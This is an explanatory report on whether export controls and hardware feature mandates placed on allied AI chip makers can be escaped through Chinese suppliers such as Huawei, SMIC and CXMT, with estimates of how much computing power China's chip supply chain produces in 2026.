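# Chinese AI chip suppliers as the limit of controls placed on allied chip makers

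## What are controls on a few dominant chip makers, and why do outside suppliers limit them?

Training and running large AI models takes specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators. A small group of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands makes nearly all of the best ones, along with their memory and the machines used to produce them. Governments that want some control over AI have therefore focused on these companies. A concentration-based control is a rule placed on a firm that dominates one layer of the supply chain, so it affects nearly everyone who depends on that layer.

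Controls on chip makers are a form of compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual argument that computing power is much easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large computing sites draw so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and regulators can count the operations a chip performs.

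Controls on chip makers bind only the firms that the governments imposing them can regulate. The United States and its chip-making partners can order Nvidia or the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to change a product, so those firms are bound suppliers. Huawei, China's main chip designer, is an unbound supplier because those governments cannot give it such an order, and the same is true of the main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, and memory maker, CXMT. A buyer who can get enough from unbound suppliers can avoid the controls.

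### How an AI chip comes to exist

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. Its main rival on the open market is AMD, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Engineers draw the circuits with electronic design automation software, which comes mostly from three firms, including the American company Cadence.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry is usually TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the finest patterns. Applied Materials,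 an American firm, supplies other chipmaking equipment. Japanese firms supply materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Shin-Etsu and SUMCO for silicon wafers, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo for the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires. A plant that lacks one essential class of machine cannot make the chips, even if it has the others.

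A processor also needs data delivered fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips placed beside the processor, provides this. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of leading US-designed AI chips by the end of 2025.

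Packaging joins the processor to the memory stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Programmers use the finished chip through its maker's software, such as Nvidia's CUDA.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated these layers are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

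| Layer | Leading suppliers | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | about 86% | no figure |
| Design software | three firms | 74% | 2,030 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | 92% in Taiwan | no figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
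| *For comparison:* cloud computing | three firms | 63% | 1,410 |
| *For comparison:* use of leading AI models | a dozen firms | 19% for the largest | about 1,150 |

As the comparison rows show, regulators look to hardware because a rule for packaging has to reach only about one firm, while a rule for model developers has to reach many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws a parallel with nuclear trade, where each controlled dual-use good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers.

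The table slightly overstates the allied position because its memory row counts three firms as the whole market, omitting the small amounts that Chinese makers produce. In general foundry work, the outside supplier SMIC already has 5% of revenue, compared with 75% for TSMC and 6% for Samsung, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026). Those figures are for the third quarter of 2026 and cover chips of every kind.

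A rule on packaging or HBM would affect little besides AI, while a rule on leading-edge wafers would also affect phones and PCs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 and 2025 the four largest American AI chip designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers but 80–85% of CoWoS packaging, even after TSMC had expanded its CoWoS capacity.

### Denial controls and feature mandates

Governments can use this position in two ways. One is a denial control, which forbids the sale of a chip, tool or part to certain buyers. The American restrictions of October 2022 on selling advanced AI chips to China are the best-known case. The newest denial control took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide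 significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered buyers.

A feature mandate allows a company to sell a chip only if the chip has a given function. Belfield argues that allied states could impose one because the latest AI chips are made entirely on their territory. The argument therefore depends on no such chips being made elsewhere.

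Three functions come up most often in the proposals, and they are not equally ready.

**Location verification** checks roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and replies, and the server times the round trip. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but making it seem nearer would require extracting the key. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and reports an estimate that setting up several dozen such servers and running them for several years would cost under $1 million. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could do the signing.

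**Remote disable**, often called a kill switch, lets someone other than the owner stop the chip. In most designs, the chip needs a signed licence that expires. If the licence isn't renewed, the chip halts or, in one scheme, drops to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari says remote disable is at the research stage and expects many states to refuse a switch controlled by a foreign government.

**Usage metering** counts the operations a chip performs, so that an inspector could tell whether someone had trained a very large model. The H100 has such counters, but engineers built them for debugging and the owner's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies might take 18 months to 4 years to develop a tamper-resistant version, which might then take another 4 years to spread widely.

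### How American rules travel abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides most of the legal authority for denying access to chips. It allows the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to regulate items subject to US jurisdiction when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Act also lets the Bureau keep the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that it judges a threat. Sellers need a licence to supply controlled items to anyone on the list.

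The list alone would miss a great deal, because a chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese company's design may contain nothing American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* cover such cases. Goods made abroad can fall under American export law if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, even a testing machine, is such a product. Whether a sale then needs a licence depends on the item and the buyer.

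The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the rule expanded. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. In 2024 BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment and chips, and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS has enforced its controls against foreign companies. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates, according to the agency's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

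Denying sales also leaves gaps, because the Entity List names particular companies and an unlisted sister company can often keep buying. A 2025 rule would have covered any firm at least half owned by listed companies, but the US government suspended it within weeks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until January 10, 2027.

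Still, all of these controls work on transfers. They can stop a lithography machine or a stack of memory from reaching a Chinese factory because the seller is bound by them and has something to lose. For the same reason, the government can require Nvidia to add a feature to its chips by making it a condition of the export licence.

Washington lacks the leverage over Huawei that it has over the dominant chip makers, though it does claim some authority over Huawei's products. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security judged that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using them would also be a violation. That warning may deter buyers with American business to protect, but it doesn't put a location check into the chips. Huawei is already refused the inputs it wants most, so it has little reason to obey a further order. Allied governments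 could offer inputs in exchange for the feature, but Huawei or Beijing could refuse. Chinese law does bind Huawei, but Beijing objected in 2025 to suspected tracking functions in Nvidia's H20 chip, so it looks unlikely to support functions that foreigners could read.

### Coverage, and why a small remainder can matter

How much a concentration-based control can reach comes down to a ratio. Let *B* be the computing power that comes from bound suppliers and *U* the computing power from unbound ones. Then

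coverage = *B* / (*B* + *U*).

Some chips are more powerful than others, so analysts usually add them up in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The figures below are invented and are in millions of units. Each later row starts from the figures in the first row.

| Case | *B* | *U* | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 19 | 1 | 95.0% |
| A feature mandate drives buyers of 1 million units to unbound suppliers | 18 | 2 | 90.0% |
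| A denial control halves unbound output | 19 | 0.5 | 97.4% |
| *B* doubles and *U* grows by half | 38 | 1.5 | 96.2% |

Denial rules can shrink *U* by cutting off unbound factories from tools and memory, at least until they find substitutes. A feature mandate does not shrink *U* and may enlarge it. The formula also overstates the coverage of feature mandates because it counts every chip from a bound supplier, including the millions sold before any mandate existed, which would lack the required feature for as long as they stayed in service.

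The last row of the table is harder to interpret because coverage and the amount of computing power outside the rules both increased. Whether that is an improvement depends on the aim of the controls.

If a government wants to know where most AI chips are, or to apply a safety standard to most commercial use, 95% coverage gets it roughly 95% of what it wanted. But if it wants to make sure that nobody trains a model above a certain size without oversight, it fails once any one actor can gather enough unbound chips to do so, whatever share the rule covers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The one million unbound units at the starting point would be enough for ten training clusters of the larger size. If the aim were to stop people running a dangerous model whose files had already leaked,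 almost any *U* would be too high.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) base their analysis of AI treaties on the same principle, that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be controlled, wherever it is. They think controlling new chips is feasible today, mainly because the supply chain is concentrated. But their scheme also requires any factory that inspectors cannot track to halt production. Allied governments could not impose that on SMIC by regulation. They would need China's consent, or some form of pressure well beyond export law.

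The critical amount also falls over time, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett collects. At the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 100,000 chips this year would need about 11,000 in two years.

Raw totals can also overstate the danger. The million units in the example would belong to many owners, most of whom would be using them for other work, and a big training run normally needs its chips wired together in one place. That requirement is weakening. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although nobody knows whether the method can scale to the largest models.

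If a government wants only to keep developers who rely on unbound chips behind the leaders, the computing power those developers need to catch up rises every time the leaders build a bigger model. The computing power used in training has doubled about every six months in the deep-learning era, according to work that Akimitsu cites. A fixed stock of unbound chips would fall behind quickly at that pace, so for this aim the growth rate of *U* matters more than its current size.

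## Which companies make AI chips beyond allied reach, and what do they still import?

China has companies in every layer of the AI chip supply chain. Allied governments can't give orders to any of them, but nearly all still rely on machines, parts or memory from allied countries. Even Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 turned out to contain Taiwanese processors and Korean memory.

### The designers

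Huawei has the largest market share of any Chinese AI chip designer. Its Ascend line includes the 910B, the 910C and the 950. The 910C joins two 910B dies (single pieces of silicon) in one package, and the 950 went into mass production this year. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek rated the 910C at 60% of the performance of an Nvidia H100, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. Epoch AI puts the 950 at about half the performance of an H100, based on its specifications, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

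Huawei plans to double computing power with each release, Eric Xu of Huawei told customers in a keynote (Xu, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, 2025). The next model, the Ascend 960DT, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027, earlier than first planned (dpa-AFX, *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027*, 2026).

Beijing-based Cambricon sells the Siyuan 590 and is preparing a successor, the 690. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that only about 20% of the company's largest dies meet their specification, and the rest are scrapped or used in lesser products.

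Alibaba (through its chip unit, T-Head), Baidu (through Kunlunxin) and the start-up Biren are scaling up production of their own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such rivals to take a growing share of China's scarce memory from Huawei. Hygon, MetaX and Moore Threads each target a different part of the market. Another small designer, Iluvatar CoreX, has become ByteDance's third-largest domestic supplier.

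These designers have mostly relied on other companies to make their processors and memory. American controls bar Chinese firms from using overseas foundries such as TSMC to make advanced AI chips, so the designers have to use factories in China.

### SMIC and Huawei's own factories

SMIC makes the processors for both Huawei and Cambricon without an EUV machine. It ordered one in April 2018, but export controls blocked the sale, according to Allen's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength. It therefore has to build up each fine pattern over several exposures, and every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

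With this method SMIC has reached 7 nm-class processes. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. The next SMIC process should increase density by only about 20%. Huawei's Xu told customers to expect factories in mainland China to trail the leading processes for a fairly long time.

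SMIC's weaker process makes worse chips, but the company can still make a lot of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. TSMC helps indirectly because Chinese phone companies such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still order processors from it, which leaves SMIC freer to use its best lines for AI chips.

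Huawei is also building its own factories, some through companies that don't carry its name. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reporting that these factories together could out-produce SMIC in 2026. When they wrote, in September 2025, SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips.

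### Almost three million dies from TSMC

For two years Huawei also got processors from TSMC, even though American rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC (Claims Journal, 2025).

Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, and Sophgo took it to TSMC as its own, according to Reuters sources cited by TechSpot. TSMC cut off Sophgo after the discovery, and the US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC, which faced a possible penalty of more than $1 billion, Verdict reported.

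Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and the researcher Lennart Heim puts the number at almost 3 million. American officials said more than 2 million, a figure that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* takes from a think-tank report. The officials' figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with the higher estimates. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for at most 1.45 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers.

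The stock should be gone or nearly gone by now. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to last no more than nine months, and in Epoch AI's model Huawei uses up the last of it during 2026. Building another stock the same way should be harder. A newer American regulation, the foundry due diligence rule, aims to prevent similar cases, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. But Patel and colleagues believe Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get server processors and network switches made at TSMC. Data centres use those parts alongside AI chips, and making them in Taiwan frees capacity at SMIC.

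A second teardown, reported by TechInsights in October 2025, found TSMC dies in multiple samples of Huawei's newer 910C, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei was therefore still selling chips in which neither of the two main components was Chinese, although the samples don't show what every 910C contains, and SMIC was also making dies for it by then.

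### Why China makes so little HBM

Processors were easier to replace than high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues report that during trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

The shortage exists even though China has a very large memory company, CXMT, based in Hefei. CXMT began in 2016 and built its technology on patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It then hired engineers from Qimonda, American companies, South Korea and Taiwan. By the end of 2026, CXMT should be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month, close to Micron's 385,000, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

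Very little of that capacity goes into HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate the HBM share at about 5,000 of 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to about 30,000 a year later. In their model, about 35% of the memory dies for an eight-layer HBM3 stack pass testing and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Stacks can crack, warp or bond badly, and taller ones fail more often. Epoch AI places Chinese HBM two generations behind the leaders.

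CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. Ordinary memory currently earns it more, and each wafer yields over three times as many bits of ordinary memory as of HBM. The prospectus for its stock-market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to expand HBM production quickly in 2027 and 2028, because state funds own a large part of the company and the government wants the memory for AI.

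The other Chinese source of HBM, XMC, is much smaller. Epoch AI assumes it makes a tenth as much as CXMT.

CXMT relies on foreign equipment too. It expected to be added to the US Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled several years' worth of tools, but it still wasn't listed in September 2025. Patel and colleagues add that Japanese suppliers could still sell it leading machines for etching through-silicon vias, the vertical holes that carry signals between the layers of an HBM stack.

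### The stockpile of Korean memory

In 2025, China relied on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it had bought before the US ban. News of the planned controls leaked almost six months before the US government announced them on December 2, 2024, and sellers then had until December 31 to comply. Samsung, which had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers, sold heavily to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks overall, including 7 million in the final month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million.

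A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for roughly 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI works out how much was left at the start of 2026 in a few steps:

- Thirteen million stacks of 16 GB each hold 208 million GB. If Huawei got 80% of them, it had about 166 million GB.
- Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 came to about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Allowing for the loss of a fifth of the memory in packaging, that used about 122 million GB.
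- The remaining 45 million GB or so, after the same packaging losses, would make about 280,000 more 910Cs.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that Huawei received 80% of the stacks. If Huawei had received only 70%, the same calculation would leave enough for about 150,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected Chinese chipmakers to run short by the end of 2025.

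### What replaced the stockpile

Smugglers have filled part of the gap by exploiting how American rules classify chip packages. The rules ban exports of HBM by itself to China, but if a package's main function is processing, whether it can be exported depends on its processor's performance. Patel and colleagues described how CoAsia Electronics and Faraday had supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, but believed this trade had stopped after they exposed it.

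The method seems to still be in use. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a November investigation by the news outlet The Information. One smuggler designs processors too weak to be useful in a data centre. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them into the mainland in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat each package until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processor away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

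According to the same investigation, Huawei has told some customers that its next chip, the 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

Prices support the broader claim that memory is scarce. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) found that Huawei had raised its indicated price for the 950DT, the higher-bandwidth version of the 950, by 20–50% in two months, to above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon,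 MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had also raised their prices. HBM is in short supply worldwide, so export controls explain only part of these increases, but Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times the price outside China.

Huawei is also designing its own memory. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company plans to present in February 2027 a type of HBM with twice as many data pins as the current HBM4 standard. A conference paper can't show that anyone can make the design in volume, and Huawei hasn't disclosed who manufactures the proprietary memory in its present chips. A teardown of the 960DT would show how much of its memory is Chinese.

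Epoch AI's central estimate is that only about 16% of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 use Chinese HBM. About a third use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and the remaining half probably use none.

### How Huawei designed around the shortages

Huawei made the 950's processor dies smaller to suit what Chinese factories could supply. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did.

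Defects land across a wafer more or less at random, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is

*Y* = e^(−*DA*),

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, of which it assumes 70% work. That makes *D* about 0.0026 per square millimetre. At the same defect rate, 18% of 665-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-millimetre dies. A wafer of the smaller ones would therefore give about twice as much working silicon. SMIC's real defect rate may be quite different, but smaller dies have the advantage at any rate above zero.

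The resulting chip is weaker. The estimates above put the 950 no closer to an H100 than the 910C was, although the two comparisons use different measures.

Huawei's second change was to split the 950 into two products with the same processor but different memory, each suited to a different stage of running a language model. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. In the second, decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and repeatedly reads the model's weights, so memory speed matters more.

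| Version | Main use | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | prefill, recommendation systems | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | decode, training | 144 GB of HBM | 4 TB/s |

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, an ordinary low-power memory that CXMT makes in quantity. Its bandwidth is only half that of the 910C, according to Huawei's own specifications, and in a photograph that may not be genuine, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Either way, using this memory in the 950PR lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most.

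Huawei also makes up for weak chips by wiring more of them together. Its current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. A new Huawei system is meant to link 8,192, but traffic between distant chips will share connections, so the system's real speed will depend heavily on the software and the task.

### Tools and parts

China is furthest from self-sufficiency in chipmaking machines. In a 2024 analysis cited by Allen, the research firm Bernstein expected China to beat its official 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-built advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

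Naura is a leading Chinese maker of equipment for chips and solar cells. AMEC is best known for etching machines. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei set up SiCarrier to copy foreign tools, and that SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion. Huawei itself has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to use in its factories and partly to take apart and copy.

Chinese toolmakers also need foreign parts. Allen says recent controls have made their work harder because they can no longer legally obtain American subcomponents or technical expertise. In 2017, in a commercial dispute over designs, the American company Veeco won a court order that stopped a supplier from selling parts to the Chinese toolmaker AMEC. AMEC sued in China, and within weeks a court in Fujian granted it an injunction without hearing Veeco's defence, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future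 of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Cutting off parts can hurt a toolmaker, but China can retaliate against suppliers that do business there.

SMIC's factories also depend on the foreign companies that built their machines. According to Allen, equipment makers used to help Chinese customers plan, install, repair and troubleshoot advanced production lines. The October 2022 controls barred American companies from providing this help for advanced chips. They can still legally provide it for older chips, and Allen suspects that some Chinese firms have lied to American suppliers to get advice for their advanced work.

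Two recent penalties show how far American export rules reach. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay over $252 million for 56 unlawful shipments of equipment to SMIC, worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, reports that the German company Exyte paid $1.5 million after distributors for its Chinese subsidiary passed items to SMIC's Beijing plant. Those items belonged to the least sensitive class that US export law covers.

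Allied controls still have large gaps. When the United States adds a tool to its list, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories place rush orders in the meantime. ASML can still sell China, including some SMIC sites, a DUV model good enough for 7 nm-class chips. Specialist parts makers in countries without matching controls, such as VAT Group in Switzerland, can also keep shipping to China. Patel and colleagues, who want stricter controls, conclude that SMIC and CXMT keep expanding because the sanctions on them are flimsy.

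### Packaging and software

Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. Foreign chip companies have outsourced this work for decades to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Tom's Hardware says China still cannot do packaging as advanced as TSMC's CoWoS. Huawei's chips already combine several dies with HBM, so China presumably lags in package size and yield.

Huawei's long-term plan depends on a packaging method it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuitry so that 7 nm-class factories can fit more transistors into the same area. Phone chips will use it first, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it in an Ascend chip before 2030. It requires machines that bond wafers copper to copper, and the leading makers are European, including EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Export controls cover few of these machines. Epoch AI notes that Chinese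 customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

Huawei relies much less on foreign suppliers for software. CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, dates from 2018 and is still years behind it. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In early 2025, DeepSeek thought Ascend and CANN would need years to become a viable alternative, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

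Huawei has since tried to make switching easier. It promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, and the Ascend 950 has hardware that supports CUDA's programming style. DeepSeek now seems more receptive to Huawei's chips. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of the new chips. Export controls may even help CANN, because they push Chinese developers onto Ascend, where they find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this process is only beginning and says Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

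### What allied governments can refuse

Allied governments can't put location verification into an Ascend chip, but they have kept SMIC's processors years behind by refusing to sell it EUV machines. Refusals also give Chinese companies a reason to find substitutes, sometimes before any rule applies to them. YMTC, a memory maker, began removing American technology from its production in 2019, when no significant US control covered it. The effort occupied more than 800 full-time staff at the company and its suppliers. Allen, who describes the campaign, points out that companies may want to replace foreign equipment without being able to, and that later controls set back YMTC's part of the industry. How long a denial control works therefore depends on how hard the denied item is to copy and whether every country that makes it refuses to sell.

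The table compares the power that allied governments have over each layer, if they act together.

| Layer | Main Chinese suppliers | What they still need from abroad | Allied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Hygon | HBM, some foundry work | Only deny |
| Foundry | SMIC, Huawei-linked plants | lithography and other tools, parts, servicing | Only deny |
| Memory | CXMT, XMC | etching and deposition tools | Only deny |
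| Chipmaking tools | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier | subcomponents, technical expertise | Only deny, with gaps where other countries sell parts |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | bonding tools | Only deny, but few controls so far |
| Software | Huawei (CANN) | little that a government could withhold | Neither |
| *For comparison:* bound suppliers | none (Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix) | not applicable | Command and deny |

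## How much computing power can China's own supply chain produce?

Epoch AI's central estimate is that in 2026 Huawei will make AI chips with the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Many of Huawei's chips use foreign memory, and those with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) add up to only about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

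### From memory to chips

Epoch AI assumes that memory limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish. It therefore estimates how much memory Huawei gets from each source and matches that memory to the chips that can use it.

- **Ordinary Chinese memory** goes into 750,000 of the 950PR, the version for processing requests. This number comes from Huawei's reported plans. Epoch AI finds it plausible because CXMT was already making enough low-power memory by early 2026.
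- **Older foreign HBM** goes into 430,000 of the 910C. The stockpile left at the start of the year would have made 280,000. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips and saved the same amount of stockpile.
- **Chinese HBM** from CXMT and XMC goes into 240,000 of the 950DT, the version for training and for generating answers. Epoch AI assumes these have 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB, since CXMT is more likely to manage stacks of eight layers than of twelve.
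- **Newly smuggled HBM** goes into another 80,000 of the 950DT. The stockpiled stacks can't be used here because they are too small and too slow.

The total is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei expects to ship the same number, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites.

The smuggling figure is the weakest of the four. Epoch AI assumed that any published revenue above the normal level at CoAsia and Faraday, the two distributors suspected of the trade, came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per GB. It calls the result highly speculative. The price now looks low, because the Shenzhen broker in Stan's account quoted about $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E, or about $167 per GB if the unit was a 24 GB stack. If the distributors charged anything like that, the same revenue would mean much less memory. But the method also misses any smuggler who doesn't publish accounts.

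### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 950's peak is about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no native 8-bit support, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. The overall total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79.

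| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | ordinary Chinese memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **about 880,000** |

The 910C is stronger than its successor on this measure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* drew the same conclusion from Huawei's roadmap.

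Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents come from 5.9 million chips, or about 3.9 per chip. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip has less than a sixth of the computing power. Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, but even at the extremes of its confidence ranges, Huawei produces at most 6% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

How much of this counts as China's own depends on whether the 950PR is included. Its memory probably comes from CXMT, and SMIC is expected to make most of the 950's processors. The 950PR and the chips with Chinese HBM together total 990,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Chinese factories could keep making these chips even if all smuggling stopped, as long as their foreign machines kept running.

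### How far Chinese memory could take Huawei by 2030

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses a forecast by Wang and colleagues that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers would rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

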